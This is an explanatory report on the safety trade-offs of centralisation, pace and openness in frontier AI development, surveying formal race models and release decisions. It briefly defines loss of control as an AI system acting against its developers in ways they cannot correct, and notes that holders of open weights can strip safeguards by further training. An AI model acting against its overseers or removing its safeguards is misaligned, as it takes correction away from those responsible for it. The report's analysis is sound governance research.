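# Centralisation, speed and openness in AI development: the safety costs of each choice

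## What the three choices are and how they are linked

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few organisations train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. In this report, "developer" means an organisation that trains frontier models, not a company that builds products on somebody else's model. Anyone who wants advanced AI to go safely has to take a position on three questions: how many developers should work at the frontier, how fast they should go, and how freely they should share their models and findings. Every answer carries some danger, and an answer to one question changes what is possible on the other two.

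### The number of developers

Centralisation is a fall in the number of independent developers at the frontier, with a single project as the limit. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined that limit for Western countries in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In the discussion of their note, they settled on a narrow definition, under which development is centralised when just one project does pre-training. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model acquires general abilities from a very large amount of data.

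Under this definition, strict regulation of many developers is not centralisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which companies hand over their safety tests, independent bodies run their own, and a regulator may eventually decide whether a high-risk model can go on the market. Ten companies under such a regulator would still be ten developers, even if a central body had to approve every attempt to train a much more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson worry about one organisation owning the only model, and a regulator can refuse permission without owning it.

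Who may use the models is a separate question from how many projects develop them. A single project could let many companies fine-tune its models (train them further for a particular purpose) and compete to sell the results. Forethought regards this as a weaker protection than having several projects, because a government or project could reverse the policy, whereas rival projects have to sell their services to survive. Conversely, five competing developers might all keep their best models to themselves. Government oversight can also vary independently, from light supervision to direct command, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) places a single state-run project at the extreme end of that range.

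### The pace of research and the date of release

Speed can mean the pace of research, which determines how soon a more capable model exists, or the time between the end of training and public release. A developer can change one without changing the other. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing GPT-4. A delay like that does not by itself slow work on the next model.

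Keeping models internal may even go along with faster work, because developers now use their own models for research. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic appears to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before public release, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5. Some models may never be released. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer on this point in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected developers to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release.

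Developers tend to concentrate their testing around release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that publicly released models are more likely to go through several rounds of testing, including by experienced outside attackers, and that it is unclear whether developers assess internal models in the same way. Delaying release therefore protects the public from a model's misuse for a while, but it offers much less protection against a model that misbehaves inside the company, where it is already in use.

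Slowing down also means different things depending on who does it. A race is a contest that rewards arriving earlier than rivals, so each party gains by going faster. A lead is the time by which one developer or group of developers is ahead of the next. Under unilateral restraint, a developer slows down or withholds a model while its rivals remain free to continue, so the delay shortens its lead. A common rule binds every developer at once, so none falls behind by obeying it.

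### The steps of openness

Openness comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, uses a similar scale.

At the closed end, only the developer can use the model. The next step is restricted access, where the developer runs the model on its own servers for selected organisations only. General hosted access extends this to customers generally, through an application or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. It can monitor use, cut off an abusive customer, and correct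 or withdraw the model.

With open weights, anyone may download those parameters, run them and modify them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi among the examples. Users gain privacy and independence from the developer. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) points out that API access does not guarantee these benefits. The developer gives up its controls. It has usually built in safeguards, which are training and filters intended to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks, but a user who has the weights can remove them with further training.

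A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual offenders but not to determined ones. Theft of weights would have much the same result as release, without the developer choosing it. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case.

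Whether a release matters depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of the tools people already have. A model no better than ten others already online adds little. Judging releases one at a time can miss their combined effect, because each can add an acceptable amount of risk while together they add a great deal.

Full open source adds the training data and code to open weights, so that others can reproduce the model as well as run it. Definitions differ on whether the data itself must be released. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share an AI system, but accepts detailed information about the training data in place of the data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reserves "fully open source" for releases that include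 the data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the detailed data information that the Open Source Initiative requires.

Publishing findings is somewhat separate from this scale. A developer can describe a new training method in a paper and keep the model private, or release weights and explain little about how it made them. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing research papers first, then hosted access, then weights. The distinction matters for racing because weights give rivals a finished model, while findings help them build the next one. Even if developers disclosed their methods completely, few organisations would have the resources to train a highly capable model, as Paris and colleagues observe.

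### Four dangers

The arguments for and against each choice usually depend on four dangers. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct. Misuse means that people deliberately cause harm with an AI model's help, for instance by making a biological weapon. Concentration of power means that a few people or bodies, perhaps those who run a company, a government or a faction within one, can use AI to escape the checks that others place on them. The fourth danger is conflict between states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain that AI could make war more likely because nobody can count it as they count missiles, so two states may both believe that they would win, and each may fear that the other is about to pull far ahead.

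Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use nearly the same list, and their ratings of possible futures show how one choice can lower some dangers and raise others. They rate a national AI project in the United States low on misuse but high on loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate light regulation of private companies high on loss of control and misuse, and medium on the other two. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course of AI development.

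Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below ten percent, and they tentatively argue against a single project because of the risk of concentrated power. People who weigh these two dangers differently could accept every entry in the following table and still disagree about centralisation.

| Position | Danger it reduces | Danger it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Loss of control: fewer rivals to hurry the work. Misuse: fewer places from which to steal weights | Concentration of power: no competitor with the skill to expose abuses. Conflict: a rival state may answer with a project of its own |
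| Many developers | Concentration of power: competitors watch one another and sell to more people | Loss of control: each developer has a reason to cut testing short. Misuse: more sets of weights to protect |
| Fast | Concentration of power in a rival's hands: the rival does not arrive first | Loss of control: less safety research before each advance. Conflict: sudden shifts in the balance of power |
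| Slow | Loss of control: more time to find and correct faults. Conflict: less alarm, if rivals slow down together | Concentration of power in a rival's hands, if the rival does not slow down |
| Open | Concentration of power: more people can run, study and adapt the models | Misuse: nobody can monitor use or restore safeguards |
| Closed | Misuse: the developer can watch and stop harmful use | Concentration of power: a few companies decide who gets what |

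Several of these entries are disputed. The benefit of speed depends on somebody gaining from winning the race, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even the likely winner would not, because racing makes catastrophe more probable. Openness may also spread less power than its supporters hope. Smith and colleagues note that dominant firms can release selected parts of their systems, benefit from outside contributions and strengthen their market position.

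Loss of control is missing from the "open" row because the evidence for a direct effect is thin. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) found no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases the risk of loss of control compared with keeping them private. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, releases open models and so has an interest in this finding. The finding also doesn't cover any indirect effect through racing.

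The last two rows are the subject of a public quarrel. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that a model released without controls is "entirely out of your hands". NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei of exaggerating the danger so that open models would become illegal and he would stay in control. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open weights. Whatever their motives, Amodei is talking about misuse and LeCun about concentration of power, and both dangers could be real.

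### How one choice moves the others

An invented example shows the links. Developer A is eight months ahead of developer B and wants to test its next model for six months before putting it to use. Its lead allows this with two months to spare. Developer C is two years behind and close to giving up.

A now publishes the weights of its current model. B studies them, uses the model to speed up its own research and cuts the gap to three months. C does the same and comes back within reach of the frontier. If A still tests for six months, B will overtake it halfway through, so A has to shorten the tests or give up first place. A's decision was only about openness, but it also brought more developers to the frontier and gave all of them a reason to hurry. Similar catching up may be happening between countries. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*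 (2026) reports researchers' view that China's embrace of open weights is narrowing the capability gap with the United States.

Suppose instead that A keeps everything secret. Its lead holds at eight months and perhaps grows, since only A can use its best model. C drops out. A has time for six months of testing, but nobody outside A can tell whether the tests take place, and no independent researcher can examine the weights. B cannot see how far behind it is, and if it assumes the worst, it will hurry anyway. If B belongs to a rival state, that state's government may treat a lead of unknown size as a threat. Secrecy gives A time for safety work, but it also concentrates power further and may raise the risk of conflict.

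A change in speed or centralisation can also affect the other choices. If A slows down alone, B takes the lead, and the pace at the frontier then depends on B's habits. If A and B merge, they can pool their computing power and move faster. Forethought points out that this speed could reduce racing later, because a longer lead leaves more time for a pause. But the merger might also prompt a rival country to combine its own developers, which would cancel the gain.

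More openness doesn't always lead to more haste, either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an ideal case in which every developer publishes every capability finding at once. No one can then get ahead, so there is no reward for racing, and developers slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the example, by contrast, A's release was one-sided and partial, as releases by real companies are.

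### Kinds of evidence

A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions and which of them the result depends on. Its numbers are only as reliable as its inputs, and Gan states that the baseline figures are not estimates of catastrophe risk. Conceptual arguments can identify a mechanism, or a flaw in someone else's reasoning, but not the size of the effect. Experiments in which people or language models take part in a simulated race can isolate a cause, although the players risk far less than a real developer does. Tests on open weights can prove that a safeguard fails, but they cannot prove that it would withstand attacks the testers did not try. Measurements show how large a lead was on a certain date, but usually not what caused it. Historical cases show that an arrangement was possible for some earlier technology, but they are few and AI differs from all of them. Case reports record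 what developers did under real commercial pressure, often in the developers' own words. Surveys show what experts and the public believe, which is a weak guide to events that nobody has yet seen. Governments may have to decide before better evidence exists, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof can leave society exposed to the harm.

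## Formal models of racing and safety

In a formal model of an AI race, developers take risks they would all prefer to avoid, usually because safety work takes time and the first to finish gains the most. The models differ on much else, including whether developers are safer when they can see one another's progress, and whether one developer can slow the race by slowing down alone. Most of these differences come from assumptions about what developers know, whether they can react to rivals, and how much a disaster would harm them.

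### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race. Each developer has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety reduces its progress by the same amount. The developer with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

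A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the developer gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two developers, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing developer can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − d, for a payoff of 1. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the loser. The trailing developer is indifferent when

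s − d = s(1 − e), so that s = d/e.

If the leader's safety exceeds d/e, its lead divided by the enmity, the trailing developer does better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. The leader therefore chooses d/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader chooses complete safety. Doubling the lead raises the leader's safety as much as halving the enmity.

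More developers usually make the race more dangerous, because they narrow the gap between first and second place. With n developers the average gap is μ/(n + 1), so it falls from a third of the range with two developers to a sixth with five. More information is also dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues had not expected. They solved the model for developers that know nobody's capability (including their own), for developers that know only their own, and for developers that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

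| What developers know | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. A developer that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, has to choose for the average case, in which the extra risk is less likely to be worthwhile. The order of the last two rows can reverse when enmity is low and μ is small, but the case in which no one's capability is known is always the safest.

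The finding that more developers make a race more dangerous has an exception. When developers know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak one is less likely to win when there are more developers. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, the formula gives a 2.1 percent chance of disaster with two developers and 0.5 percent with five. A large μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking, so this exception applies to races that are already fairly safe.

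The model's results depend heavily on enmity, which nobody has measured for real companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives two reasons why enmity might be low: the advantage of arriving first may be modest, and a disaster might wreck the economy that every company depends on. The model also assumes that each developer chooses once and cannot respond to the others' choices, and this assumption affects the finding about information.

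### What a month of delay has to be worth

The safety levels in *Racing to the Precipice* have no units, whereas Gan modelled a similar conflict in calendar time. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the developer chooses how much goes to capability research. A larger share for capability research ends the period sooner but leaves less time to build up safety knowledge, and that knowledge makes every later model less dangerous. If one developer causes a catastrophe, all of them lose what they have at stake.

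The central question is when a developer would accept one more month of delay. The benefit of that month is the amount by which it lowers cumulative hazard. Hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already, and cumulative hazard is its total over the whole period. A month of delay valued at 1 percent lowers that total by 0.01.

If a common rule delays every developer by a month, nobody's chance of winning changes. The only loss is that the payoff comes later, which Gan discounts at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. The industry as a whole should therefore accept a one-month delay if it removes at least 0.25 percent of hazard.

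A developer in a race has more to lose. Suppose that three developers are level, so that each has a one-in-three chance of a commercial prize that makes up half of everything at stake. Arriving a month early would raise a developer's chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth about 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. Adding the 0.25 percent for earlier payment, it gains 2.75 percent from each month it saves. But its own work produces only a third of the industry's hazard, so slowing down alone removes only a third of what a joint slowdown would. It will not give up the 2.75 percent unless a month is worth three times as much, or about 8.3 percent. For N developers, the condition for accepting the month is

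value of a month ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning (0.075 a month in the baseline) and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. The racing developers' threshold is 33 times as high as the one under a common rule, so they turn down many months of delay that would benefit them all.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
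|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in this table is close to a halt. Capability still advances, because computing power keeps growing and even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research. A government that would tolerate only a year of delay gets well under half of the benefit.

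The comparison between two, three and four developers rests on the convenient assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount, developers may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises with their number in the cases Gan calculated.

Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Similarly, a milder limit of 10 percent research lowers the probability to 68 percent if it applies to one developer and to 52 percent if it applies to all three.

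Gan also applied the model to voluntary safety audits of the kind that six companies accepted in September 2026. The audits could lead every developer to put more computing power into safety research but would leave each free to choose its speed. If safety research rises from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing developers put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent. With the same share for safety under a common rule, the probability is 4.1 percent. If audits instead make safety research more productive, developers again respond by going faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement.

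### How far the results depend on the inputs

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing developers would spend exactly half of their computing power on capability research. The row for three racing developers is therefore an input to the model, and the model adds the comparison with the other rows.

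That comparison depends heavily on the inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing developers' threshold falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's. If the full-speed probability is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three developers settle at 50 percent research, because impatience and the shared hazard are enough to push them past that level. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, although the researchers were answering a broader question than what would happen in a full-speed race.

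κ is just as important and harder to observe. At half the baseline value, three racing developers use 8 percent of their computing power for capability research, take 29.4 months and face a 49 percent probability of catastrophe. At twice the baseline value, they go as fast as they can. κ depends on how easily customers switch to a better model that comes later, so a market with little loyalty to the first arrival would be safer.

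Gan also asked how much of the racing comes from the prize and how much from each developer counting only its share of the hazard. Removing the prize's dependence on speed lowers the probability to 12 percent, and making each developer count all of its own hazard lowers it to 33 percent. The effects of the two causes multiply, so each one's share depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule in the baseline, and 44 percent when the full-speed probability is 25 percent. The direction of the main result holds under most of these changes, but the claim that competition for the prize is the larger cause does not.

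### What changes when developers can watch and react

In Gan's model, developers choose one research share and keep it for the whole period. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers observe each other and can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of public institutions, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. If either developer goes above the threshold, a disaster that would end both developers' profits becomes possible. "Pacing" means moving along with the threshold.

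Each company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. If one company slows from full speed to the speed of the threshold while the other races on, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both slow down, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because it also benefits from its rival's slower progress. Fudenberg and Koh show that lasting restraint is impossible when the hazard of racing is below the smaller amount. When the hazard is above the larger amount, constant racing can't last, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. When the hazard is between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so neither company can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

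In the worked example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which is high enough to justify a joint slowdown but not a lone one. A company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. If it expects the rival to slow down too, slowing is better for both. The two companies can therefore end up either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. One arrangement that works is for each to pace as long as the other does, and to race forever after any breach.

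This result is more hopeful than Gan's because it doesn't require a government to impose anything, but it does depend on each company seeing a breach quickly. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a lag between when a company builds a model and when its rival can observe it. During the lag, a company can race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out. If the threshold moves at half of full speed, a company that hides its progress for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At moderate levels of danger, companies keep pacing themselves only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators who work within a company and report on its internal models would shorten the lag.

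*Racing to the Precipice* found the opposite in its model, where knowing a rival's capability made the race more dangerous. Developers in that model cannot reward or punish each other, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of their own. This is more realistic because real developers constantly revise their plans, but it does not mean that every kind of disclosure helps. Learning that a rival has slowed down gives a developer a reason to slow down too, but learning that the rival is a week behind may not.

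Transparency also has a drawback when companies can react. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies advance until they stop for good, and all of the danger comes from developing the technology, so stopping ends it. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, competition carries the technology further than a monopolist would, but only up to a definite limit. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. At intermediate speeds, each company would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Faster detection shortens that wait and makes it more attractive, so a moderate improvement in transparency can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, though a larger improvement restores it.

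Trust also affects whether companies stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both companies are willing to stop. When it is moderate, the companies may either stop at once or race to disaster.

Between states, the chance to react may make matters worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, models the United States and China as players that would do best economically by cooperating but sabotage each other in equilibrium. Its later versions add repeated dealings, decisive new weapons and the option to strike first, and each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Results on companies may not carry over to governments, because a company that discovers a breach can only speed up, whereas a state can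 attack.

### Racing for something with negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe if it does. In the model, when a fixed total of resources is spread over more companies, they put more of it into speed, which makes the race faster and more dangerous. Gan reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which each additional developer brings its own computing power.

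Once the number of companies passes a critical threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda explained why to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it raced, so staying out offers no protection, and if others are racing anyway, it may as well try to win. Executives who warn of disaster while building the technology may therefore be sincere. They may also support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds every company relieves the pressure to cut safety.

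More money or computing power always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer when the number of companies is below the critical number, because companies that expect to gain from AGI put some of the extra resources into avoiding a catastrophe, but more dangerous when the number is above it. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few developers. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough support to pursue both capability and safety.

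Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about whether one company can slow the race. If a company can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A cautious public project could have the same effect. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each will own whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is less. With four developers, the threshold is eight times. Nobody knows these ratios for the real industry, so we can't tell from either model whether rivals would follow a company that holds back.

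### When liability or customers reward safety

All of these models leave out some reasons for a company to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies lose only their own future profits in a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also bore some of society's losses, which legal liability is one way to achieve. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models companies that could learn more by waiting but rush ahead because a rival might get there first. The race stops only if the companies themselves bear the losses from ruin, and Tan derives the level of private liability at which waiting becomes worthwhile again. Sharing the prize also helps, since it reduces the advantage of going first. Smaller disasters that serve as warnings do not help, because the winner still takes everything.

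Liability is more plausible for serious but survivable harms than for an extreme catastrophe. A company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets, and after the worst outcomes there might be no court to enforce a judgment.

Customers can reward safety too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which does not use a formal model, argues that safety is hard to separate from product quality. Businesses do not want a model that leaks their data or ignores instructions, so strong competition should lead AI companies to invest a lot in preventing many ordinary accidents. The paper finds that companies neglect catastrophic risks, and it cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies regularly lose sales over ordinary failures, but a catastrophe that has never happened does not affect sales until it occurs, and the loss then falls on everyone.

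Gan's model leaves sales to customers out of what developers try to maximise, so it cannot show whether competition for customers would offset the race. Such competition might do so if the work that makes a product reliable also makes a much more capable system controllable. If the two kinds of work are largely separate, customers could be satisfied with models whose successors nobody can control.

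### When delay does not reduce risk

In Gan's model, slowing down reduces risk only if developers learn more about safety in the extra time. In the baseline, delaying by a month from the racing pace cuts hazard by 10.8 percent because developers reach each later stage with more safety knowledge. It also adds 2.6 percent because people spend another month with dangerous models in use, but the net effect is lower risk. If safety research produced no new knowledge during the extra time, the added exposure would make slowing down riskier, and even a rule binding all developers would have them go at full speed.

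The balance also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan's baseline attributes half the danger to using models of a given capability and half to training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows, so a halt to training ends only the second half. In *Racing to Ruin*, existing models pose no danger, so a halt is completely effective. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models already above the safety threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. It always catches up, because the paper assumes that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do. This takes for granted that people can learn to control a more advanced AI without building it, which is what sceptics of a pause most doubt.

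A second problem is that computing power keeps growing during a delay. It doubles every six months in Gan's baseline, so a developer that holds back reaches the later stages with much more of it. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent extends the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months. By the same equations, a developer that halts capability research for the first twelve months and then returns to its old share finishes only about five months late. It resumes with four times the computing power and at first advances twice as fast as it would have done. A pause that doesn't restrict chip production therefore adds less time than its length suggests. The loss would be smaller if more computing power also sped up safety research, which Gan's model does not allow for.

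The third case, and the one people in the industry raise most often, is a race against less careful rivals. Suppose a careful developer has an 80 percent chance of arriving first and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while its rival would have a 40 percent chance of causing one if it arrived first. The overall risk is 16 percent. If the careful developer slows down, halving its own risk to 5 percent but reducing its chance of arriving first to 50 percent, the overall risk rises to 22.5 percent. If the rival's risk were also 10 percent, the same slowdown would reduce the overall risk from 10 to 7.5 percent. Gan's model assumes that all developers are equally careful for a given research share, so it cannot represent a race against a less careful rival.

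*Racing to the Precipice* can represent something like it. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level was 0.4. If the leader makes a small concession and raises this to 0.5, the trailing developer overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to about 70 percent. If the leader instead commits irrevocably to complete safety, it still loses the race, but the trailing developer can win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20 percent.

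The argument from careless rivals therefore needs evidence about how careful the rival is, how close behind it is, and how it would respond. In the American debate the rival is usually China. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that if the United States races to win, it could provoke China into racing too. If they are right, a model that treats the rival's speed as fixed overstates how much a country loses by slowing down.

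## Formal models of releasing or withholding a model

Most formal models of AI races treat a developer's methods as private. Publishing those methods narrows the gap between rivals, and releasing a finished AI model also helps people outside the race, including both attackers and defenders. Different formal models cover these two effects, and a policy that looks good in one can look bad in another.

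### How publication can tighten a race or end it

If developers promptly publish their code and findings, everyone works with the same algorithms, and competitors differ only in computing power and data. Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that this would bring more developers near the frontier and shrink the leader's lead. The leader, like developer A in the earlier example, might then be unable to finish six months of safety work without losing first place. A safety method that makes the AI run more slowly poses the same problem, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it and stay ahead. If enough developers are close behind, at least one of them will probably proceed without adequate safeguards.

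Openness makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom adds that openness can also raise the chance that a small group makes the decisive discovery. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes five ideas, and that a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each idea within a year. Ten such researchers working together have a 65 percent chance of finding each one. If both have to find all five ideas themselves, the team is nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed as the individual. If four of the ideas are already public, the team is only 6.5 times as likely. If progress is limited by computing power rather than ideas, openness favours whoever can buy the most computing power, usually governments and large companies.

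Openness also lets outsiders look for faults. Bostrom thinks this may help safety more than capability, because developers get constant feedback on what their AI can do but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. He still judges, on balance, that a closer race would increase existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). His advice therefore depends on what a developer shares. He regards sharing safety techniques as plainly good if it doesn't reveal too much else. He also favours openness about goals, because rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success (those with less "enmity", in the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*) have less reason to hurry.

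Findings published many years before the decisive stage of AI development would have spread by then even without publication, so publishing them early does little to make the final race closer. A developer could publish openly at first and stop later, but if it keeps that option, nobody can rely on its promise to share the benefits.

Gan found that complete and immediate publication ends the race, because all research then advances one shared frontier and no developer can improve its own chance of winning the prize. With three developers, a little extra research by one adds as much to the industry's hazard as it would on a private frontier, but brings arrival forward by only a third as much, for all three. The added hazard and the gain from receiving the prize earlier are therefore each a third of what they would be if all three did the extra research, so the developer weighs them in the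 same proportion as a common rule would. In the baseline, the average share of computing power used for capability research falls to 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule.

Both results can hold because Gan's holds only if developers publish everything immediately. If a developer's findings reach its rivals six months late, it has a six-month head start, which in Gan's calibration raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 percent when the other two are level. Keeping research private gives a developer a similar reason to speed up. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, can read what others publish without publishing anything themselves.

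The developers in Gan's model are also more alike than real ones. They all have the same computing power, so those that share a frontier arrive at the same time. In Bostrom's account, differences in computing power still separate developers that share every algorithm, and those differences could restart the contest. Gan's developers also stand to lose equally from a catastrophe, so none is the reckless competitor that Bostrom expects in a large enough field.

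The effect of openness also depends on whether one developer publishes its work or all of them do. Bostrom argued that a rule requiring openness from everyone could speed up or slow down progress, because companies may invest less in discoveries that competitors can copy for free. One developer's decision to publish leaves its rivals' incentives to invest mostly intact and gives them new material, so it probably speeds up progress. Real releases are usually decisions by single developers, so they are much closer to Bostrom's case than to Gan's.

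### Who gains from a release

Withholding an existing AI model delays only the people who cannot get something comparable elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formalises this point. In its formal model, a developer has an AI that is useful for both attack and defence, for example because it finds weaknesses in software. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal its weights, buy access through intermediaries or switch to a foreign model. Many defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, lack those options. The third group is opportunistic misusers, who have little skill or money and use whatever is easy to get.

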